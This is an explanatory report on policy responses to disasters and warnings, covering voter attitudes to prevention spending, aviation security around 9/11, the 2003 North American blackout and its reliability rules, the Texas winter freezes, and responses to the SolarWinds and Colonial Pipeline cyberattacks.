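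Finally, voters may be shortsighted. Healy and Malhotra found that relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters did not seem to care only about the most recent spending. But *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) found that mayors gained from a disaster shortly before an election and not from one six or nine months earlier. Healy and Malhotra's comparison could easily have missed an effect that lasts a few months. Neither result shows how much voters value protection that may not be needed for twenty years.

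In a later article for Good Authority, a political science website, the researchers wrote that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way. They said voters may not know about preparedness spending.

### How rational voters could punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that prevention could lose votes even if voters were fully rational. In their mathematical model, voters do not know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

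An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose 80 of every 100 politicians are honest and the other 20 would use a prevention programme to enrich their friends. Each must choose a small programme or a large one. If the politician is honest, voters would be better off with a large programme, but they can see only how much a politician spends, not why.

Five of the dishonest politicians would gain so much from a large programme that they choose it even if it makes them lose the next election. The other 15 would rather stay in office, so they choose a small one. Suppose the honest politicians also choose small programmes. Every large programme then comes from a dishonest politician, and voters are right to remove anyone who chooses one. Of the 95 politicians who choose small programmes, 80, or about 84 per cent, are honest. A new candidate has only an 80 per cent chance of being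 honest, so voters do better to keep an incumbent who chose a small programme.

If an honest politician chose a large programme, voters could not tell her from the five dishonest ones, and she would lose. She will therefore choose a small one if she values another term more than the programme. As a result, 95 of the 100 incumbents win re-election, although voters know that nearly all of them are spending too little.

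Voters can't easily solve this by promising to reward prevention. On election day they want the more honest candidate for the next term, and they take a large prevention programme as a sign of dishonesty. That would change if all honest politicians spent more on prevention, but no single politician can change voters' expectations. Voters may be less suspicious of relief because they can see the damage it is meant to repair.

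Some experimental evidence suggests that people think about leaders' motives in this way. *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023) describes a game in which citizens could contribute money to prevent a disaster. A leader knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less, and contributed less, when the leader could profit from any excess. This suggests that people withhold money when they see a reason for leaders to mislead them, but a game can't show how much such suspicions affect real elections.

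### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that other researchers had inferred what voters want from how they vote. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, they explained the difference between prevention and relief, then asked which the government should prioritise. Of the respondents, 69 per cent chose prevention, 20 per cent chose relief and the rest chose "other". Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

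People may give the answer that sounds more responsible, so the researchers looked for signs that these preferences were genuine. Before mentioning either prevention or relief, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30 per cent mentioned prevention and 33 per cent mentioned relief. Later, on a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among respondents given only arguments for it and 0.72 among those also given arguments for relief. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, which is some evidence against the suspicion in the example above.

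The researchers also asked each respondent how they would vote in four cases, where a governor seeking re-election had increased spending on prevention, on relief, on both or on neither. Any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

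To compare these answers with real votes, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster prevention. They found 12, including 11 referendums that state legislatures had put on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of those 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums over a similar period. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly below average. The result suggests that voters don't especially dislike paying for prevention, but it is too weak to suggest a special preference for it.

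The researchers found a statewide poll for only one of the measures, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which provided $4.1 billion for flood control. In the poll, 59.6 per cent of those with an opinion supported it, and 64.3 per cent of voters then approved it. But Healy and Malhotra had used the same measure as an example of a disaster making prevention popular. Experts had called the state's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, yet large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast, and supporters cited the hurricane in their ballot argument.

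Researchers also disagree about what the same survey answers mean. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, the median person gave preparedness 48 per cent of the $100 million and relief the rest. Bechtel and Mannino saw this as opposition to long-term investment, while Gilens and colleagues saw it as support. Gilens and colleagues' reading seems more natural, since by Bechtel and Mannino's own figures the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. On average, people gave preparedness only about $5 million more after reading that investment could have cut Katrina's damage from $100 billion to $7 billion.

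In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who learned what their state spent thought it should spend about six times as much on each. This is weaker evidence than a choice between preparedness and relief would be, because it is easy to want more of everything.

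### Why voters may want prevention and not reward it

The election and survey results are compatible, because voters can't reward prevention work they have never heard of, even if they would approve of it. In the governor experiment, all the participants had just read what the governor spent on prevention. Few real voters know what their own governor spends, and Gilens and colleagues note that the news media tend to cover a disaster's immediate effects.

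Some evidence suggests that voters respond to prevention when they notice it. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in counties with the programme than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

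But lack of information may not be the whole explanation. People in the governor experiment weren't disaster victims waiting for money, and for them relief meant higher taxes. In the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied, taxpayers across the country paid for the federal money that counties received, and only direct payments to individuals won votes. Someone may think prevention is the better policy and still be more grateful for a cheque. Gilens and colleagues also suggest that politicians listen more to small, vocal groups, such as disaster victims, than to the wider public.

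Healy and Malhotra's method could also have missed some rewards for prevention. They compared counties within each election, so they would not have detected credit that voters everywhere gave a president equally for preparing the country. A better test, which none of these studies used, would be to tell randomly chosen voters before a real election what their politicians had spent on prevention, and then see how they voted.

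Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The legislators in Anderson and colleagues' study reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than to their views on relief. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief by the 2035 Initiative based on the study, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. This belief could sustain itself, because a politician who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it, and the next election seems to confirm that they don't care.

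Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short telling officials who expect voters to ignore or punish prevention that "you are wrong". That claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The surveys suggest that politicians could win votes with prevention if voters knew about it, but the election results give little reason to think that voters usually know about it.

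A disaster can draw attention to prevention, but often not for long. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were different, so the real decline was probably smaller. Protection work can take far longer than two years. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees there. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

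Healy and Malhotra think governments do invest in some kinds of prevention. After 11 September 2001, the United States invested heavily in protecting passenger jets. Unlike levees, airport security is visible to voters every time they fly.

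## Aviation security before and after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. American officials had spent the previous five years trying to improve aviation security, but they were mainly worried about bombs in luggage.

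### The Gore Commission

TWA Flight 800 exploded near Long Island on 17 July 1996. Many people believed that a bomb had destroyed the plane, so eight days later President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, with Vice President Al Gore as chairman. FlightGlobal notes that a bomb had not caused the explosion.

Some of the work had started earlier. An advisory committee of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had formed a group to raise permanent security standards only hours before the crash, according to the *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (2004). Flynn was the FAA's head of security from 1993 to 2000.

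In its final report of February 1997, the commission recommended more bomb-detection machines and sniffer dogs, fingerprint checks for airport staff, and certification of the companies that screened passengers. It proposed about $100 million a year in federal money for equipment. Flynn thought this showed little urgency. Airports needed well over 1,000 machines to screen all checked luggage, and the budget would pay for about 50 a year, so buying them all would take at least twenty years.

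The commission had first wanted airlines to ensure that no bag flew without its owner. In its final report, it asked for this only for passengers selected by a computer profile or at random, and airlines could screen those passengers' bags instead. Airlines had objected to the cost and delay of checking everyone. Public Citizen's *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* cites an FAA-funded study that put the cost at 25 to 52 cents per passenger, with an average delay of seven minutes on 14 per cent of flights. The Nation's *Boodle & Airline Security* adds that airlines feared that longer queues and talk of hijacking would put people off flying. Both publishers were critics of the industry, but the airlines' objection was weak if the study was right.

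### Warnings about hijackers

The 9/11 Commission's staff statement *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* says that for twenty years, auditors from Congress and the Department of Transportation had reported serious weaknesses in passenger screening. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to certify screening companies, but the agency hadn't finished the rule for doing so by September 2001. Several FAA witnesses called the slow rulemaking process the "bane" of aviation security. The agency also had to promote the industry it regulated.

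Nobody had hijacked or bombed a plane inside the United States for more than a decade, and many people in the aviation system took this as evidence that screening worked. This was a mistake, because a period without attacks does not show that screening would stop one. One official told the inquiry that the agency thought it had won the battle against hijacking. In a poll in the late 1990s, 78 per cent of respondents called poor maintenance a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism.

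A few people had already tried to use airliners as weapons. In 1974 Samuel Byck stormed a jet at Baltimore, planning to crash it into the White House, but it never left the gate. In December 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an Air France jet, and French officials suspected that they meant to destroy it over Paris. Commandos stormed the plane at Marseille. The FAA's security office had considered the possibility of suicide hijackings since at least March 1998, but in presentations to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, it discounted them because "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

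JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005) notes that the FAA received at least 52 warnings about al-Qaeda between April and September 2001, none specific enough to call for particular precautions. The agency urged airlines to be alert but ordered no major new measures against hijacking. Its priorities had some basis in experience, since bombs on aircraft had killed many more people than hijackings had.

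The commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman gave a much broader warning. In 1999 it predicted that Americans would probably die in attacks on American soil, possibly in large numbers, and in January 2001 it recommended a new homeland security agency. A congressman introduced a bill that March, and in May the White House began its own review. Neither had led to a new agency by September.

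### Which recommendations would have hindered the attack

The inquiry's staff thought that several of the hijackers probably carried small knives, which airlines allowed if the blade was under four inches long. The hijackers used no bombs and, by most accounts, no guns. Flynn explained that passengers had many more innocent reasons than harmful ones for carrying such knives. Airlines had picked out nine of the 19 hijackers for extra scrutiny that morning, but this affected only their checked luggage, and several had none. Crews had been trained to cooperate with hijackers and get the plane safely to the ground.

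| Earlier proposal | Progress by September 2001 | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Match bags to passengers | Airlines matched or screened the bags of selected passengers only | None, because the hijackers boarded with their bags |
| Buy bomb-detection machines | 101 in use by mid-2000 | None |
| Add 114 bomb-sniffing dog teams | Teams rose from 87 to 174 | None |
| Check the fingerprints of airport staff | Few checks on new screeners, according to Public Citizen | None, because the hijackers came through passenger checkpoints |
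| Certify screening companies | Rule unfinished | Small, because screeners would have returned small knives |
| Use intelligence on suspected terrorists to screen passengers | Fewer than 20 names on the FAA's list | Possibly large |
| Design stronger cockpit doors | Standards in preparation since 1999 | Large, if crews kept the doors shut |

Most of the Gore Commission's proposals would have made no difference on 11 September, even if airlines had carried them out in full. The main exception was its recommendation that the FBI and CIA find a way to use intelligence on suspected terrorists in passenger screening. The State Department's watch list contained tens of thousands of names, including those of two hijackers on Flight 77. Flynn believed that refusing to let known suspects board could have disrupted the attacks and perhaps defeated them completely. That is plausible for Flight 77, but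 stopping the other three hijackings would have depended on police uncovering the rest of the plot in time.

Stronger doors alone might not have been enough. The hijackers could have threatened passengers or flight attendants until a pilot opened the door, as the pilot's training would have encouraged. Airlines would also have had to change that training, which required someone to believe that hijackers might crash the plane. The passengers on Flight 93 came to believe it when they heard about the other crashes by phone, and they fought back within an hour of the second crash in New York.

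The Department of Homeland Security opened on 1 March 2003, about seventeen and a half months after the attacks. If Congress and the White House had moved equally fast after the Hart-Rudman commission proposed a new agency in January 2001, it would have opened in July 2002, too late to help prevent the attacks.

### How long protection took

The Aviation and Transportation Security Act became law on 19 November 2001. It made passenger screening a federal job and required stronger cockpit doors. The table lists the time each measure took to become a legal requirement separately from its full response time.

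| Measure | Legal step | Time after the attacks | In place | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cockpit locks | FAA permission, 9 October 2001 | 4 weeks | By the deadline of February 2002 | About 5 months |
| Federal screeners | Act, 19 November 2001 | 10 weeks | November 2002 | 14 months |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | Act, 19 November 2001; FAA rule, 15 January 2002 | 10 and 18 weeks | 9 April 2003 | 19 months |
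| Secondary cockpit barriers, on new aircraft only | Act, 5 October 2018 | 17 years | From 25 August 2026 | Almost 25 years |

The Act also required airports to screen all checked luggage for explosives by the end of 2002, although some got more time. At the Gore Commission's rate of spending, screening all luggage would have taken until about 2017. Passengers helped pay for the new system through a fee of $2.50 per flight.

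The FAA published its cockpit door rule 126 days after the attacks, whereas its screening rule was still unfinished after five years. The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) explains that an international working group had already been developing security standards for aircraft design, including cockpit protection, since 1999. Congress also told the agency to issue the rule without first asking for public comment.

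Airlines then had another 449 days to install the doors. Each door had to withstand handgun bullets, grenade fragments and blows of 300 joules, 50 per cent more than the toughest existing standard for doors. Karen Walker reported for FlightGlobal that much of the certification was unfinished a few months before the deadline. Engineers were struggling to design a door that kept intruders out and also met safety standards for a sudden loss of cabin pressure. According to Flight International, the FAA claimed full compliance on time, with new doors on 5,800 aircraft in the United States and 10,000 worldwide.

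The FAA had estimated that a door would cost $12,000 to $17,000 to buy and install. Including extra fuel for the added weight, it expected the industry to spend $107 million to $140 million over ten years. Airlines actually paid $23,000 to $55,000 per aircraft for the kits. Even at the highest price, doors for 5,800 aircraft would have cost about $319 million, while the FAA expected another such attack to cost tens of billions. If the loss were $30 billion, the doors would be worth buying if they reduced the chance of an attack by slightly more than one percentage point over their lifetime. In 2000, an official who considered suicide hijackings practically impossible might still have rejected the doors. Officials' belief that this kind of attack was unlikely therefore explains the delay better than the price does.

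### Whether officials learned or reacted

The 9/11 Commission's staff called government and industry "highly reactive" because they had built most of the aviation security system in response to particular incidents. In *The World Changed Today*, Birkland (2004) found that Congress responded to the attacks largely with older proposals, though he saw some innovation in cockpit security. According to the FAA, specialists were already working on standards for stronger cockpit doors, so the door itself seems less new. The larger change was to require stronger doors on thousands of aircraft already in service.

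There is some evidence of social learning, a changed view of the problem itself. The Gore Commission had concentrated on people who might destroy an aircraft. After the attacks, officials also planned for people who might use one as a weapon. Although the hijackers had used only passenger planes, the FAA's 2002 rule covered cargo planes that already had cockpit doors, because the agency reasoned that someone could board one and use it in the same way. But the FAA's *Flightdeck Security on Large Cargo Airplanes*, issued in July 2003, let cargo airlines adopt approved security procedures instead of installing the required doors. The procedures may have been adequate, but the requirement had become easier to meet within two years of the attacks.

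New protection can also take attention away from other dangers. In *The Plane Truth*, Cobb and Primo worried after the attacks that security was overshadowing ordinary aviation safety. They urged lawmakers to work on systematic problems, such as the outdated air traffic control system, instead of regulating in reaction to events.

### The locked door and the second barrier

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain tried to break down the door but failed. Crew members had an emergency code for opening it in case the pilots lost consciousness, but a pilot inside could override the code. The override made sense as a defence against hijackers, who might force a flight attendant to reveal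 the code.

In 2002 the FAA required airlines to give flight attendants a way into the cockpit if a pilot became incapacitated, and suggested that an attendant could sit there whenever one pilot left. US airlines adopted this practice, but European rules didn't require it. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. In 2016 it allowed airlines to decide for themselves after assessing the risk.

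The crash shows that a defence against people in the cabin can help a dangerous person in the cockpit. The doors may still have been the right choice, because nobody knows how many hijackings they have prevented.

The doors also give no protection while they are open. Pilots have to open them to use the lavatory and collect meals, and an attacker could then rush the cockpit. A secondary barrier closes off the area outside the cockpit before anyone opens the door. It must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, long enough for someone to shut and lock the door again.

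Congress ordered these barriers for new passenger aircraft in 2018, and the FAA issued its final rule in 2023, with a deadline of August 2025. Airlines asked for up to 24 more months to train their crews, and their trade groups argued that manufacturers were only then getting the barriers certified. ALPA (2025), the pilots' union, called the request a "stalling tactic", but FlightGlobal reports that the FAA granted one year.

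The requirement finally took effect on 25 August 2026 (Runway Girl Network, 2026). Unlike the door rule, it doesn't cover aircraft already in service. An FAA advisory committee made recommendations about those aircraft in September 2025, but the committee's report didn't require anyone to install anything (Airways, 2026). ALPA expects airlines in the United States to receive more than 150 new aircraft with barriers by the end of 2026, and wants the FAA to require barriers on the rest of the fleet.

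## The 2003 blackout and binding rules for the power grid

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power failed across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), about 50 million people lived in the affected area. The outage cut off 61,800 megawatts of electricity demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Unlike suicide hijackings, large blackouts had happened several times before, and the Senate had passed the main legal remedy three years earlier.

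### How the failure spread

Power companies can't store much electricity, so their plants have to produce it as customers use it. Electricity flows along every available line at once, and when one line shuts down, its share moves instantly to the others. A line that carries more power heats up, stretches and sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits and protective equipment disconnects it. Operators therefore have to run the grid so that losing its most important line or generator wouldn't overload the rest. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to get the grid ready to withstand another.

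Operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost their safety margin without knowing it. At 13:31 a generator on Lake Erie shut down, and the company had to import more power. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software in its control room stalled. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the backup server failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the company's technicians, who restarted the first server but didn't tell the operators about the problem or check with them that the alarms worked. The operators had no separate signal to tell them the alarms had failed, so they assumed that no alarms meant no problems on the grid.

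Three of FirstEnergy's main lines, all carrying power within their normal limits, then touched overgrown trees and shut down, the first at 15:05. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because their own outdated information showed nothing wrong. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but one of its analysts had switched off the automatic schedule of a monitoring program to fix an error and had gone to lunch without switching it back on.

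By about 15:46, only a deliberate blackout around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented a larger one, and even that may have been too late. Operators would have had to cut off at least 1,500 MW, about 2.4 per cent of the load the grid eventually lost, but they did not do so.

At 16:05:57 another major line shut down, this time without touching a tree. Relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, detect short circuits by their high current and low voltage, and the overload had produced similar readings. The power moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them for the same reason, in what engineers call a cascade. It spread faster than anyone could intervene, and within about seven minutes more than 508 generators at 265 power plants had shut down. The cascade stopped where denser networks could absorb the surges. Some areas that had separated from the failing grid kept their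 power because they had enough generation of their own.

### Earlier blackouts

The task force compared the failure with earlier ones, including these four:

| Blackout | People affected | Load lost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, November 1965 | 30 million | Over 20,000 MW | A relay disconnected a line at a setting that operators didn't know about |
| New York City, July 1977 | 9 million | 6,000 MW | Lightning struck several lines, and another later sagged into a tree |
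| Western North America, 2 July 1996 | 2 million | 11,850 MW | A line sagged into a tree, and a relay wrongly disconnected a second line |
| Western North America, 10 August 1996 | 7.5 million | Over 28,000 MW | Several lines sagged into trees, and operators didn't realise how vulnerable the grid had become |

The 1965 blackout led the industry to set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968. NERC wrote standards for running the grid but relied on peer pressure and mutual interest to get utilities to follow them. This was reasonable at the time because most utilities were regulated monopolies that could recover the cost of reliability from their customers.

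After each major blackout, experts recommended improvements such as better tree trimming, clearer displays and more training. Some existing defences were not in use. In August 1996, for example, an automatic scheme for limiting blackouts in the West was out of service. If it had been working, the grid would have lost less than 7,200 MW. Operators could also stop a failure by acting early. On 3 July 1996, the day after the first western blackout, similar trouble began, and an operator contained it by cutting power to some customers.

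The task force called several causes of the 2003 blackout "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts and concluded that the industry had not done enough to carry out past recommendations. NERC found that FirstEnergy and other organisations had violated its standards seven times, but NERC had no power to enforce those standards. Some of the standards were also too vague, and none set detailed requirements for testing critical monitoring systems, problems that penalties alone would not have fixed.

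### Why the bills stalled

In the 1990s the federal government opened the wholesale electricity market to more competition, and companies that had cooperated on reliability became rivals. Oil & Gas Journal's *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* cites an industry estimate that transactions between regions rose from 25,000 to 2 million between 1995 and 2000. A NERC spokeswoman told the journal that people had "an economic incentive not to follow the rules". During a heatwave in 1999, one Midwestern utility took power from the grid that it wasn't entitled to and faced no penalty.

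Government advisers had proposed binding standards before the blackout. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1998) called the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable". It proposed that an industry body write the standards and that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, approve them and oversee their enforcement. Stock exchanges already worked in a similar way under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A NERC panel also called for mandatory rules in 1997.

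The legislation faced some serious objections. Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005) report in *Electric Utility Restructuring* that opponents thought FERC lacked experience with reliability. They add that companies might break a standard if doing so earned them more than the penalty, and that weak standards would not prevent blackouts even if everyone obeyed them. But these objections don't seem to be what stopped the legislation. According to the Congressional Record, NERC and a broad coalition of industry groups jointly proposed the language of a bill that the Senate considered in 2000.

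The Senate passed that bill in June 2000. Oil & Gas Journal's *Electricity legislation goes to US House* (2000) reported that two Republican chairmen in the House were negotiating a much broader electricity bill and disagreed over its wording. The Senate's bill went no further, and Congress later put the reliability provisions into a large energy bill.

The blackout did not immediately break the deadlock. The Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Energy Legislation, 108th Congress* records that the House approved the energy bill by 246 votes to 180 in November 2003, but that three days later the Senate voted 57 to 40 to end debate on it, short of the 60 votes needed. The dispute was largely over whether to protect the makers of MTBE, a fuel additive blamed for polluting water supplies, from legal liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better Prospects for Energy Bill in the Senate*.

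Congress could have passed the reliability provisions separately, but the Senate majority leader had said he would not bring up individual parts of the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Policy* (2003). In March 2004 Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, began trying to pass the provisions separately anyway. In *Stand-Alone Reliability* (2004), she complained that the larger bill was holding them "hostage".

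Her complaint was partisan, but a lobbyist for MTBE producers described the strategy in similar terms. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Senate Won't Act Now on Energy Bill*) that the energy bill could pass with "politically popular initiatives like ethanol and electricity as drivers". This suggests that a focusing event can delay a ready solution as well as help it. The blackout made the grid provisions more popular, and therefore more useful to people who wanted votes for the rest of the bill. Those people then had a reason not to let the provisions pass alone.

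The blackout did keep pressure on lawmakers to pass a bill. Philip Sharp, a former congressman who had led the advisers' work in 1997, told the same newspaper that lawmakers would be in political trouble if another blackout happened before they acted.

### Nearly four years to enforcement

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations. The most important was for Congress to pass the reliability provisions already in the energy bills. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, write that the blackout "cemented the need" for a system that had appeared in draft bills as early as 1998.

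| Step | Date | Time from the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Government advisers propose binding standards | November 1997 | 5 years 9 months before |
| Senate passes a reliability bill | June 2000 | About 3 years before |
| Task force publishes its recommendations | April 2004 | About 8 months after |
| President Bush signs the Energy Policy Act | 8 August 2005 | Almost 2 years after |
| FERC completes rules for the new system | 2 February 2006 | About 2 years 6 months after |
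| First standards become enforceable | 18 June 2007 | 3 years 10 months after |

The response therefore took nearly four years, about half of it after the law passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Policy Act of 2005, P.L. 109-58* explains that the Act gave FERC 180 days to write rules for certifying a reliability organisation. FERC finished two days early, certified NERC in July 2006 and approved the first 83 standards in March 2007.

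If the House had passed the Senate's bill by the end of 2000 and the later steps had taken 22 months, as they eventually did, binding standards would have been in force by about November 2002, nine months before the blackout. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, wrote in 2004 that earlier legislation would have prevented it. But he had campaigned for such a law, and the task force said only that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout. The task force's more cautious view seems right. Penalties would have given FirstEnergy a stronger reason to trim its trees and test its alarms, but NERC would also have needed to write clearer standards in time.

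Some improvements came before Congress acted. NERC announced a programme of corrective measures in February 2004, and the regional coordinator finished the monitoring tools that were still being developed when the blackout happened.

Cascading blackouts still happened after the standards became binding. On 8 September 2011, the loss of a power line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout that cut off about 2.7 million customers, including all of San Diego. Federal investigators again found that operators knew too little about conditions on neighbouring grids. The standards may have prevented other failures, but large blackouts are too rare to tell how many from a simple count.

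### Cold weather in Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). FERC doesn't regulate its wholesale market, but the reliability standards under the 2005 Act apply there too, so from 2007 NERC and FERC could have required Texas power plants to prepare for winter.

In December 1989 cold weather shut down many power plants in Texas, and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had to cut off customers in turn. Plants' pipes and instruments can freeze in such weather unless owners insulate or heat them. The state's utility regulator recommended better protection but did not require it, and over the years many owners let their preparations lapse. Another freeze in February 2011 caused more rolling blackouts, and federal investigators found that many of the plants that failed had also failed in 1989.

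The investigators recommended better winter preparation, but the industry adopted voluntary guidance instead of a binding standard. Utility Dive (2021) reports that cold weather endangered power supplies in parts of the United States again in 2014 and 2018. After the 2018 event, federal investigators called for mandatory standards, but NERC was still drafting them when the worst freeze came.

That freeze began in mid-February 2021. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was out of service, nearly half of its highest winter demand that year, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). Operators in Texas and neighbouring regions cut off 23,418 MW of load, the largest deliberate cut in American history. This step, which FirstEnergy's operators had failed to take in 2003, probably saved the Texas grid from complete collapse. But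 more than 4.5 million people in the state lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). State officials eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm.

In September 2021, FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said, "This is a wake-up call for all of us," and added that nobody had acted on the recommendations from 2011. Texas had already passed a law that June, and a state rule required power plants to make their first winter preparations by December, less than ten months after the freeze. FERC approved NERC's first winter standards in August 2021, but they did not take effect until April 2023, after Winter Storm Elliott had forced utilities in the Tennessee Valley and the Carolinas to cut off customers in December 2022. ERCOT avoided blackouts during that storm. The state's new rule may have helped, but the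 cold in Texas also didn't last as long as it had in 2021.

### Why some failures changed the rules

The scale of a failure matters but doesn't fully explain when governments imposed binding rules. The 1965 blackout affected 30 million people but led only to a voluntary council, probably because utilities then had less reason to break its rules. Large numbers of deaths weren't necessary either. Supporters of the 2005 Act could point to economic damage and disruption, though in Texas the deaths made the harm from inaction much harder to ignore.

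Proposals were ready in both 2003 and 2021, which helped, and smaller, earlier failures may have prompted that work. The advisers proposed binding grid standards the year after the western blackouts of 1996, and NERC began drafting its winter standards after the 2018 freeze. A failure that seems to have changed nothing may make it easier to respond to a later one. This fits research suggesting that repeated experience of a problem opens policy windows more often than a single event does.

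The 2011 freeze is the hardest case to explain, because regulators already had the legal power to act and investigators knew that the voluntary approach had failed after 1989. But nobody had a binding winter standard ready, and the blackouts lasted hours instead of days. Companies also had different interests. Before 2003, many utilities wanted binding rules because a rival that broke the voluntary ones could endanger the whole grid. Winter protection would have cost plant owners money that they might not have recovered in the competitive Texas market. With so few cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

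### The winter rules now

The first federal winter standards mainly required plans, training and information about how plants would cope with cold. A stricter standard, which took effect in October 2024, covers the equipment itself. Owners must use local records since 2000 to calculate the temperature that each plant's location fell below in only 0.2 per cent of winter hours, or about four hours in an average winter. Each plant must have freeze protection suited to that temperature, or its owner must have a plan to correct any shortfall. Owners can claim exemptions where protection isn't practical, and a revised version that took effect in October 2025 tightened the checks on those claims. In September 2026 FERC published a review of how the grid had performed in that year's Arctic cold.

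These standards don't cover the gas wells and pipelines that supply many power plants. According to Utility Dive, 57 per cent of the generating units affected in February 2021 ran on gas, and their main difficulty was getting fuel. Texas adopted winter rules for critical gas facilities in 2022, but a power plant elsewhere can meet the federal standard and still have to shut down because its gas supply has frozen.

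## Cyberattacks and the security rules that followed them

The law that followed the 2003 blackout also let NERC's binding standards cover protection against cyberattacks. FERC approved the first of these cybersecurity standards in January 2008, before any confirmed cyberattack had caused a blackout. Most other American industries had only voluntary guidance. In August 2012 a Senate bill on protecting critical infrastructure got 52 of the 60 votes needed to end debate, even though its sponsors had already made its security standards voluntary to win support.

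### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to monitor their networks. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid malicious code in updates it sent out from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The hackers then spied on a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a security firm, found the code while investigating a theft of its own tools and disclosed it on 13 December 2020.

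The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had just checked 23 agencies against seven basic practices for managing risks from technology suppliers. None had fully adopted all seven, and 14 had adopted none. The GAO gave officials a restricted version of the report in October 2020 and published it two days after FireEye's announcement. Following the practices might not have kept the hackers out, because the updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature and a careful customer would have installed them promptly.

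President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the disclosure. He gave agencies 180 days to encrypt their data and adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. He also wanted the government's software suppliers to show that they developed their products securely, which was the part of the order most closely related to what had gone wrong. Agencies didn't start collecting signed statements from suppliers until June 2024. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

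### Colonial Pipeline

Five days before Biden signed the order, Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on its business computers. Criminals had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut down its pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the pipeline's controls. The line carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast and stayed shut until 12 May. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran out, partly because people bought more than they needed. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

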